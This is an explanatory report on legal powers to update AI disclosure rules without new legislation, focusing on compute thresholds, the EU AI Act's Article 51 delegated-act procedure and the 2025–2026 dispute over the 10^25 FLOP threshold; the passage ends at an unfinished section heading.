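# Legal powers to update AI disclosure rules without new legislation, and how fast they work

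## What an updating power is and which parts of a disclosure rule it can change

An AI disclosure regime requires developers of AI models to notify a government, send it reports, or publish information about what they have built. Governments began writing such rules for the largest models in 2023. Most of the rules sort developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number has grown several-fold every year, so a threshold that covered a few companies when lawmakers chose it may soon cover dozens. An updating power is any provision that lets someone other than the legislature change the rules afterwards, or that formally starts a change.

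Five regimes matter here. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) to document them. It imposes heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report for each model and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and gives a state agency a role in making the rules. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called it similar to the final SB 53. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree. The US federal government also had a regime under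 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of models above 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Why legislatures leave some details open

A legislature can always update a law by passing another one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that California has done this several times with its data breach notification law, widening the information it covers as new threats appeared. The EU did it with the AI Act in May 2026, when the Parliament and the Council adopted an amending regulation. But passing a law is a cumbersome way to update a detail that everyone expects to go out of date. It requires a majority and a place on the agenda, and once a law is open for amendment, legislators can reopen parts that nobody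 meant to touch.

In many laws, the legislature decides that a duty exists and roughly who it covers, then leaves the details likely to go out of date to a body that can act faster. EU law explicitly allows legislators to delegate only the non-essential parts of a law. According to Recital 173 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act delegates powers to ensure that the framework "can be adapted where necessary". In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission describes the legislative procedure as the normal way to amend it and its own powers as exceptions for certain parts, including the systemic-risk threshold.

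There are also arguments against delegating. Companies plan large training runs months ahead and want to know which duties will apply, and a threshold that an official can change by order is harder to plan around than one in a statute. The choice of who must report is also partly political, since it decides which firms carry the burden, so elected legislators have some claim to make it themselves. California's legislators expressed a similar view in SB 53. They wrote in its findings that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", according to the text reproduced in AGORA (2025), an online collection of AI laws.

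### The parts of a rule

Suppose a country passes a law requiring any company that trains an AI model with more than 10^25 operations to send the Ministry of Technology a summary of its safety tests within 30 days of releasing the model. This rule is crude, but it has every part that a real disclosure rule has.

*Who is covered.* Coverage depends on the compute threshold and, about as much, on the definitions around it, so whoever can rewrite those definitions can change who is covered without changing the threshold. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^24 operations on a first training run and another 5 × 10^24 on later reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the company must report only if "trains" includes the later stage. SB 53 counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.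 It also places extra duties on "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million a year. If affiliates' revenue didn't count, a rich company could avoid those duties by putting its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

*What they must disclose.* The ministry gets a summary of safety tests but might instead want the full results, or an account of anything that went wrong after release. SB 53 requires every covered developer to publish seven basic items about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

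*When and how often.* A disclosure due thirty days after release comes too late if the ministry is meant to react before the public gets the model. SB 53 requires most of its disclosures at or before deployment. Developers have 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify themselves.

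An updating power can also change who receives a disclosure. A report to a ministry reaches officials, while a published report also reaches competitors, journalists and customers, which gives the company more reason to redact it. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, may adopt regulations that let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, even if California receives no report under that rule.

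Bommasani and colleagues similarly divide incident reporting into events, information, reporting parties and recipients. They recommend starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, because broad criteria in other fields have buried the useful reports, and then widening the set as evidence comes in. They suggest that legislators consider giving agencies enough authority to widen it. Without that authority, the narrow set may become permanent.

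### Four kinds of power

Updating powers differ most in their legal force. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Kind of power | Who decides | Who can block the change | Can it create a new duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to the legislature | An agency recommends; the legislature decides | The legislature, by doing nothing | No |
| Non-binding guidance | The agency that applies the law | Usually nobody in advance; a court may later read the law differently | No, though companies often follow it |
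| Decision about one company | The regulator | A court, if the company challenges the decision | Yes, for that company, from duties already in the law |
| Binding general rule | A regulator or government, within limits in the law | Courts, and in some systems the legislature by veto | Yes, for everyone the rule covers |

With an advisory power, the invented ministry would write to parliament each year to say that the 10^25 threshold no longer makes sense, but parliament would not have to act. SB 53's yearly review of definitions works this way. California's Department of Technology recommends changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in its explanation of the law. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, the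 procedure by which a US agency issues binding rules. Advice is an updating power only in a loose sense, but it qualifies because it puts the question before the legislature on a fixed date.

Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets the law. The ministry might announce that it reads "trains" to include reinforcement learning. This would not change the duty, and a company that disagreed could challenge the interpretation in court. Few companies want to be the test case, so guidance often influences behaviour more than its legal status would suggest. The European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 to explain which models count as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission changed its position on several points after a consultation. The law firm expects the guidelines to keep changing with the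 technology.

A decision about one company can cover a model that falls below the compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a single model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, which Bommasani and colleagues summarise, include the size of the training data, benchmark results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The designated provider then has the same obligations as every other provider in that tier. Because its competitors gain no new obligations, this power is better suited to exceptions than to a threshold that has become outdated for models in general.

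Only a binding general rule changes the law for everyone. If the invented statute let the ministry amend the figure by order, the ministry could replace 10^25 with 10^24 for every company in the country. In the EU, the equivalent is a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can veto. In the United States, it is normally a rule that an agency makes after publishing a draft and taking comments.

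Even a binding power can change only the parts of the rule that the statute names. For example, a ministry that can change only the threshold for coverage could bring a hundred more companies under the rule but could not require any of them to report incidents.

### Why lawmakers counted operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with decimals. For a typical language model, training takes about six operations for each parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

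6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOPS measures speed in operations per second. The 2023 US order used both, the first in its figure for models and the second in its figure for computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the cluster figure as 10^20 operations per second together with fast networking. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days, but real training runs operate well below full speed.

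A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Lawmakers use thresholds in many fields. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of US banks, which face closer supervision from $250 billion in assets. The harm that worries legislators comes from what a model can do and how people use it, and compute measures neither. The case for using compute anyway is mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues that compute correlates with capability and risk, that a developer can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate a run's compute while budgeting for it, but test results exist only after training and user numbers only after release, so a rule that depended on either could hardly impose a duty before the model was built.

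The claim about verification is weaker in practice. Whoever runs the data centre could in principle check a developer's figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime had set up an independent technical means of doing so. Outsiders who work from public information can only estimate. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, infers compute from benchmark scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It listed 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out.

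Compute also misses some of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capabilities from below a threshold. Developers can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use more computing power when the model answers questions, which is called inference. The existing compute-threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* surveys attach no duty to computing power used for inference, and changing the threshold number does not close this gap. Both the Centre for the Governance of AI's paper and Bommasani and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues also want legislators to provide for replacing the metric as well as the value, which a power limited to changing "the figure" would not allow.

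### Tightening, loosening and standing still

Tightening a rule means making it cover more developers or models, or require more of those it covers. Loosening is the reverse. Lowering a threshold therefore tightens a rule.

Take five companies under the invented rule, and let each one's largest training run grow 4.6-fold a year, the trend that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates for the largest runs. (Companies further back may well grow more slowly, so the table simplifies.)

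| Company | Largest run today (FLOP) | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^27 |
| B | 4 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 |
| C | 8 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| D | 3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| E | 5 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Today the threshold of 10^25 covers A and B. If the ministry lowers it to 10^24, the rule also covers C and D. If the ministry raises it to 10^26, only A has to report. If the ministry does nothing, the rule will cover A, B, C and D after a year, the same four companies that lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover immediately. After two years it will cover all five. To keep the duty on A and B alone, the ministry would have to multiply the threshold by about 4.6 every year.

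Banks' assets grow much more slowly than that, so a fixed threshold can work for years in banking law. In AI law, a fixed threshold covers steadily more models without any official deciding that it should. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect the number of new models crossing a fixed threshold to rise each year.

Whether that is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced developers has to rise as they grow, but there is an argument for lowering one meant to pick out models that can do serious damage, since better methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described both pressures to the law firm Pinsent Masons, saying that large numbers of models had probably passed the EU threshold and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown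 that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. People who agree that a threshold needs updating may therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher figure to spare local firms, which would loosen the rule.

A legislature could also write a threshold that moves by itself, without anyone having to issue an order. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028. But a model's status would then depend on what other companies do. If the invented rule were rewritten this way, company B would owe a report today on its model of 4 × 10^25 operations, because A's largest run is only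 five times bigger. A year later, an identical model would require no report, although it could do just as much harm.

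## The European Commission's power to move the systemic-risk threshold

The EU AI Act places a general-purpose AI model in its stricter systemic-risk tier if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises whenever the leading developers improve, but the threshold that settles most cases in practice, 10^25 FLOP of training compute, does not rise automatically. Article 51(3) makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for keeping the threshold in line with the standard. In December 2026, the threshold was still the one that legislators wrote into the Act.

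### Article 51, clause by clause

Under Article 51(1), a model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" (point (a)), or if the Commission designates it individually (point (b)). Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

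A model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the Commission needs no evidence about what it can do. The provider has to argue that its model is an exception. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that the provider may do so by pointing to the model's "specific characteristics". The presumption doesn't apply below the threshold, but a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations can still have high-impact capabilities under point (a), and the Commission can still designate it. Raising the threshold would therefore end the presumption for some models without exempting them. In practice the difference is small, because a provider below the threshold has little reason to volunteer for heavier duties.

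The Act explains the figure in Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties themselves. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describes 10^25 as an initial threshold. It counts all computation used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. It also says the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, should consult scientists, industry and civil society about later adjustments.

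Under Article 51(3), according to the text on the European Commission's website, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in the two preceding paragraphs and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. It must do this in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

"Shall" normally imposes a duty in EU law, so the Commission is obliged to update the threshold, but "when necessary" considerably weakens that duty because the Commission decides whether an update is necessary. The Act sets no date for updating the compute threshold, and other parts of it are stricter. The Commission says in its published answers that it must review every year whether the list of high-risk uses of AI needs changes. Article 2(13), which legislators added in 2026 to deal with overlaps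 between the AI Act and product-safety laws, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "By 2 August 2027", according to the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

EU governments can sue the Commission for failing to act, but such a case is harder to win over the AI threshold because the law sets no date for updating it. Sweden won a case over hormone-disrupting chemicals, where there was a deadline. The Biocides Regulation required the Commission to adopt delegated acts defining those chemicals by December 2013, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled in Sweden v Commission, case T-521/14, that the Commission had broken the law by failing to do so. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to convince the judges that an update had become necessary, and EU judges usually give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions of that kind.

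Article 51(3) refers to "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 lists no number. Carey reads the sentence as a power to adjust both the compute figure and the test for high-impact capabilities, though the wording may just be loose drafting. On a broad reading, the Commission could redefine which models belong in the tier, which would be hard to reconcile with the treaty.

### What a developer must do above the line

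Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Moving the threshold changes which providers also have to meet the additional duties for models with systemic risk, but it leaves the basic duties the same for most companies.

The earliest extra duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks after a provider's model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from early 2025, developers allocate computing power well in advance and can therefore know before training ends. If a company decides in January to spend 2 × 10^25 operations on a training run that starts in April, the two weeks arguably begin in January. If the threshold were 10^26, the company would not have to notify the Commission,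 and the AI Office might learn of the model only from the launch announcement.

Providers in the tier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that run it against intrusion. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they submit notifications and incident reports to the AI Office through a confidential platform. Companies that have signed the voluntary Code of Practice also submit their safety framework and a report on each model. Most of the disclosure that the threshold triggers therefore goes to a regulator and never reaches the public.

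Developers who release a model under a free licence and publish its parameters do not have to give documentation to authorities or to companies that build on the model, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. Raising the threshold would restore this exemption for some developers whose models are now above it, so open-model developers have a particular interest in where it is set.

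### Which way the power points

Of the two technical developments that Article 51(3) names, more efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two can drift. Take the 4.6-fold yearly growth in the largest training runs that Epoch AI extrapolates, and assume, purely for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Starting from 10^25, a threshold that follows the largest runs stands after two years at

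10^25 × 4.6² ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP

while a threshold that follows a fixed level of capability stands at

10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The two figures differ by a factor of about 190.

Most of the legal text supports moving the threshold with the frontier. High-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models, and under Article 51(3) thresholds should reflect the state of the art. In its answers from early 2025, the Commission said an update should ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". It added that the set of covered models may change as society adapts to more capable AI. On that view, a model that was alarming in 2024 may deserve less attention once banks and hospitals have strengthened their defences against it.

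But reaching the frontier can come to require less compute. Suppose the leading model took 5 × 10^26 operations and a rival matched its results with 8 × 10^24. The rival's model would have high-impact capabilities by definition, but the presumption wouldn't cover it. The Commission could designate a single such model individually, but if there were thirty, lowering the threshold would be the sensible remedy. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the existing threshold, listing efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) as reasons why compute thresholds were becoming less effective.

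The Act's logic therefore supports raising the threshold if the smallest amount of compute developers currently use to match the best models is well above 10^25, and lowering it if that amount has fallen below 10^25.

Carey objects that the definition of high-impact capabilities is recursive, because it covers whatever exceeds today's best, and that any threshold derived from it is based on models that already exist. He thinks legislators postponed deciding which risks matter and left companies with a threshold that gives them little guidance about the future. The objection that the threshold is backward-looking is fair, though it applies to any standard defined relative to the frontier. The charge that the definition is empty seems too strong, because testers can compare a model with the most advanced ones that exist at any given date. The Act doesn't specify how close a model must come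 to "match" them or how many models count as the most advanced, but a delegated act on benchmarks could settle both.

Under a relative standard, a model can also leave the tier while remaining just as dangerous. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. But legislators wrote a relative definition, so the Commission has to work within it.

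### What the treaty allows

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Only Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, can decide essential elements. The treaty doesn't say what makes an element essential, and judges have decided this case by case.

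Parliament v Council, case C-355/10, concerned patrols at sea. The Schengen Borders Code allowed additional measures on border surveillance without new legislation, and the Council used that power to adopt rules under which border guards could stop, board and search ships and take the people aboard to a country outside the EU. In September 2012 the Court of Justice annulled the rules. Provisions that require political choices belong in legislation, the judges held, and so do powers that interfere this deeply with people's fundamental rights. (The power came from an older procedure, but the court has since applied the same test to delegated acts.)

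The compute threshold is hard to call an essential element of the Act, because it does not authorise coercive action such as boarding a ship, and the legislators themselves named it as something the Commission may change. The existence of a stricter tier, its application to models with high-impact capabilities, and the duties it carries are more likely to be essential, because they seem to be the Act's political choices.

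A delegated act can fail even when the law plainly leaves the details to the Commission, as litigation over vacuum cleaners shows. The Energy Labelling Directive was meant to tell buyers how much energy appliances consume during use. In 2013 the Commission adopted a delegated act for vacuum cleaners that relied on tests with an empty bag or dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, sued. In 2017 the Court of Justice held, in case C-44/16 P, that information about consumption during use was an essential element of the directive, so the Commission had to choose a test that reflected normal use. The General Court annulled the act in November 2018 because testing vacuum cleaners empty did not meet that requirement.

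#### Could the Commission cut the number to 10^24?

Article 51(3) does not limit the direction or size of a change, but the threshold is supposed to indicate how close a model is to the most advanced ones. Carey counts around 25 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and 63 that had reached 10^24 by December 2024. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would therefore have added dozens of models, many of them far from the best of their time. If the Commission could show that developers now matched the most advanced models with 10^24 operations, the lower figure would probably stand. If it argued only that such models were dangerous in their own right, it would face the same problem as in Dyson, because it would not be measuring what the legislators asked it to measure.

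A smaller cut, say to 5 × 10^24, would be easier to defend, because judges rarely question exactly where the Commission sets a technical threshold.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission raise the threshold to reflect the state of the art. A rise to 10^26 based on a careful study of current models would have a strong legal basis, but justifying it as help for European companies would invite a claim that the Commission had used its power for a purpose the law doesn't mention.

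#### Could it replace compute with another measure?

Many people want the Commission to move the threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticised the reliance on single-dimension thresholds as a departure from the Act's original, technologically neutral design. Whether the Commission could respond by delegated act depends partly on how two verbs in the Act are interpreted.

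Parliament v Commission (case C-286/14) concerned an EU fund for transport, energy and telecommunications links. The law let the Commission adopt delegated acts "detailing" the funding priorities, and the Commission inserted a new part into the law's annex to do so. Parliament objected to this method, though not to the priorities themselves, and in March 2016 the Court of Justice agreed. Changing or deleting what the legislators wrote requires a power to amend, while a power to supplement only lets the Commission add detail in a separate act that leaves their text intact. The court annulled the delegated act but kept its effects in place for up to six months while the Commission adopted a new one.

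Article 51(3) lets the Commission *amend* the thresholds and *supplement* benchmarks and indicators. The Commission can therefore replace "10^25" with "10^26" in the text of the Act. It can also adopt a separate act that, for example, treats a certain score on difficult scientific and programming tests as evidence of high-impact capabilities.

It is much more doubtful that the Commission could replace compute with a test score in Article 51(2). It could be argued that a threshold includes its unit, and that under Recital 111 thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, which compute may cease to be. However, the same recital refers to supplementing the compute threshold with benchmarks, and the Commission's early answers mention only a new value or additional thresholds. The notification duty is also designed for a quantity that developers know in advance, unlike a test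 score.

The Commission could reach nearly the same result more safely by raising the compute threshold to cover only the very largest training runs and adopting a separate act on benchmarks for models below it. Compute would then serve mainly as an early warning, and most classifications would depend on test results.

### From draft to binding rule

The steps come from Article 97, which governs all delegated acts under the AI Act, the Commission's own working rules, and a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions on better law-making. The table's time limits for Parliament and the Council follow the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 97*.

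| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The Commission | None |
| Consultation | Experts whom each member state designates | None |
| Public feedback | Anyone who wishes to comment | Normally four weeks, under the Commission's own rules |
| Adoption | The commissioners | None |
| Notification | The Commission informs Parliament and the Council | As soon as it adopts the act |
| Objection period | Parliament or the Council may veto | Three months, or six if either extends it |
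| Early clearance | Parliament and the Council both promise not to object | Any time before the objection period ends |
| Publication | The EU's Official Journal | The act takes effect 20 days later unless it names another date |

The national experts advise but have no vote. Article 97 requires the Commission to consult them before it adopts the act, but doesn't say for how long or what happens if they all object. Article 97 doesn't mention public feedback, but the Commission normally posts a draft online and takes comments for four weeks, and officials can revise the text afterwards. A change with large economic effects may also call for an impact assessment, which can take far longer than the comment period.

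Once the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council can accept or reject it but cannot rewrite it. Either can block it alone. Under the treaty, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, to do so, so absent members in effect count in the act's favour. The Council needs 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany, for example, would need 18 other governments to join them in blocking a threshold they disliked.

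Legally, the act could take effect within days of adoption if Parliament and the Council both cleared it at once, though Parliament would have to fit the matter into its calendar. Without early clearance, the process takes at least four months or so, with four weeks for feedback and three months for objections. If the objection period runs to six months, the total is about seven months. Publication can add up to 20 days in either case. These figures exclude drafting, which has no time limit.

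For example, if the Commission posted a draft on 7 December 2026, it would be open for comment until 4 January 2027. If the Commission adopted the act a week later and notified it the same day, the objection period would end on 11 April, or on 11 July with an extension. The new threshold could then apply by early May without an extension, or around the beginning of August with one.

Some EU laws have an urgency procedure, under which a delegated act applies immediately and Parliament and the Council can object afterwards, but Article 97 does not include one. If a dangerous type of model appeared just below the threshold, the Commission could not lower the threshold immediately, but it could designate individual models in the meantime.

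The Commission also needs to consider when a new threshold takes effect. If it lowered the threshold, companies with models between the old and new values would immediately meet it, and the two-week notification period might start for all of them at once. A careful draft would include a transition date. If the Commission raised the threshold, companies that had already notified a model would want to know whether their duties end.

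Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after publication or on a later date, and delegated acts already in force stay valid. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on how it has used the power by about the start of November 2028, and the term then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects by about 1 May 2029.

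A company that objects to a new threshold normally has about two months from publication to ask the General Court to annul it. Suing would probably not delay the rule. Dyson took five years to win its case, and shops displayed the disputed labels from September 2014 until it won.

### The dispute over 10^25, from 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Carey expected the Commission to use its power often because training compute was growing so fast. Pressure to use it began before the duties applied.

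On 20 January 2025 the French government sent the Commission a paper on simplifying EU rules. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France asked for an urgent review of the threshold and its related criteria and indicators. France wanted the update finished by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models would start. It also called for a "legislative pause", with no change to the law itself. Article 51(3) was the way to meet both requests, because it lets the Commission update the threshold without new legislation.

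The timetable was barely possible. A four-week feedback period starting the day the French paper appeared would have ended in mid-February, and a three-month objection period straight after it would have ended in mid-May. That left less than three months for drafting, expert consultation and publication. If Parliament or the Council had extended the objection period once, the act would have missed the deadline, even if officials had finished a draft the day the paper appeared.

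The duties began in August 2025 with the original threshold. At the end of July, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would inform member states of its plan to update the threshold on 18 September, at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings together national representatives. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and prominent advocate of AI safety measures, was among the experts who supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already lets providers argue for an exception, so the proposal presumably meant an easier or clearer way to do it. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

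A separate delegated act could move faster than a legislative package and would not reopen the rest of the AI Act. But a separate act under a "when necessary" clause lacks the political sponsor and schedule that a package has.

If the Commission had gone ahead after the September meeting and notified an act at the start of November 2025, the new threshold could have been in force by February 2026, or by May with an extension. The procedure was therefore short enough to finish before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines, but the Commission did not decide to start it.

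In February 2026 a review of the compute threshold appeared on an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a report by the news service MLex. The criteria for systemic risk were among the items that the Commission had moved down. An implementing act on procedures for enforcing the general-purpose rules came first. This order makes sense for an office about to start imposing fines, since it needed enforcement procedures more urgently than a better threshold. A year earlier, LexisNexis had described the Commission as under-resourced for this work.

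However, a review is only preparation for a delegated act. The list also came at a bad time, because the Commission would have had to notify an act by 2 February 2026 to be certain that even an extended objection period would end by 2 August.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to cross the line in the coming months. He saw a conflict between adapting the rule and keeping it predictable for companies. The concern has some merit. A provider might spend a year building a compliance team for a model of 3 × 10^25 operations and then find that it no longer needs one, and a provider just below the line will fear that it will have to build one. But leaving the figure unchanged creates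 more uncertainty than a fixed yearly review would, because companies cannot tell how long the figure will last.

Legislators had their own chance to move the threshold in 2026, when they adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version from October 2026, explains that this regulation addressed problems such as missing technical standards. The amendments added delegated powers to the list in Article 97 but did not change Article 51. The Commission's online edition of the Act, which reflects the law as of 27 July 2026, marks every amended passage and shows none in Article 51.

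Enforcement therefore began on 2 August 2026 with the Act's original threshold. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office would start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, including the requirements for the most advanced models on cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of human control.

Attention turned to enforcement in the autumn, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies' leading models would almost certainly fall in the systemic-risk tier whether the threshold was 10^25 or 10^26, so the dispute over the threshold matters mainly to companies whose models use less compute. Even a better threshold would achieve little if nobody could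 check which models exceed it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups and two members of the European Parliament argued that the heaviest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute.

When the AI Board met again on 18 November 2026, its agenda, as Uuk summarised it, included a review of technological developments but no item on the threshold. In late November the Commission's website still listed the threshold as 10^25. No draft delegated act to change it appears to have become public by early December, though officials may have prepared one internally. Even if the Commission adopted one that month, Parliament and the Council could keep it from taking effect until June 2027.

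## EU powers over what must be disclosed, and the quicker instruments

Moving the compute threshold changes which companies owe the heavier duties, but not what kinds of information the AI Office gets about the models it already supervises. To change that, the Commission can rewrite the lists of what developers must document. This requires a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council has months to object to. Other instruments avoid that wait: guidelines, a code of practice, decisions about single models, and implementing acts, which a committee of national representatives controls.

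### The lists of what developers must document

Providers of general-purpose models must generally prepare two files. The first describes how the company designed, trained and tested the model, and the AI Office can ask for it at any time. The second goes to downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, and explains what the model can do and how to integrate it. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents of the first file and Annex XII those of the second. Under Article 53(6), the Commission may amend both annexes "in light of evolving technological developments" (European Commission, *Article 53*, online edition of the current text).

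The table sets this power beside the others that affect documentation, designation or the checking of high-risk systems.

| Provision | What the Commission may do by delegated act | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(6) | Amend Annexes XI and XII | Technological developments | None |
| Article 53(5) | Set methods for measuring and calculating what Annex XI asks for | Documentation should become comparable and verifiable | None |
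| Article 52(4) | Specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model | None stated | None |
| Article 11(3) | Amend Annex IV, the documentation for high-risk systems | Technical progress, and a need for the information to assess compliance | None |
| Article 30(2) | Amend Annex XIV, the codes that define what a testing body may assess | Technical progress, new knowledge or new evidence | None |
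| Article 2(13) | Limit duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products | Product-safety law protects people at least as well | 2 August 2027 |

#### Adding one item to Annex XI

Suppose the Commission wanted to know how much computing power a model uses when it answers questions, which the compute thresholds ignore. Annex XI has two sections. All providers who owe the file must supply the items in Section 1, and providers of systemic-risk models must add those in Section 2. Point 2 of Section 1 ends with item (d), on training compute, and item (e), on energy consumption. The core of the delegated act could be a single instruction:

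> In Annex XI, Section 1, point 2, insert: "(f) the computational resources that the model uses for inference, including the typical and the maximum number of floating point operations per request."

Providers must keep the file up to date, so the new item would apply to models already on the market and to later ones. A careful draft would give companies a few months to start measuring. The item would not reach most open models, because the exemption for those below the systemic-risk tier covers both files. If the Commission wanted the figure only from the largest developers, it could put the same words in Section 2. Article 53(6) is a power over content, but the Commission's choice of section also determines which developers must provide the figure.

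The legal justification would be easy here, since models that reason at length before answering are plainly a technological development. An item on a company's lobbying spending, for example, would be much harder to justify, because no change in technology has made it necessary, even if officials have good reasons to want it.

The new item would also leave the rest of the duty unchanged. Article 53 itself says that the AI Office receives the file "upon request", so only legislators can make filing automatic. The Commission also could not use the annex to make the file public. The public receives only a summary of the company's training content. The AI Office provides the template for that summary and could revise it without a delegated act, as long as the questions still concern training content.

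A larger gap is that none of the Commission's delegated powers, which are all listed in Article 97, covers Article 55, which sets the additional duties for systemic-risk models, including incident reporting. The Commission could therefore use a delegated act to add a question about safety tests to Annex XI, but not to add a new kind of incident that companies must report.

#### Deciding how to measure

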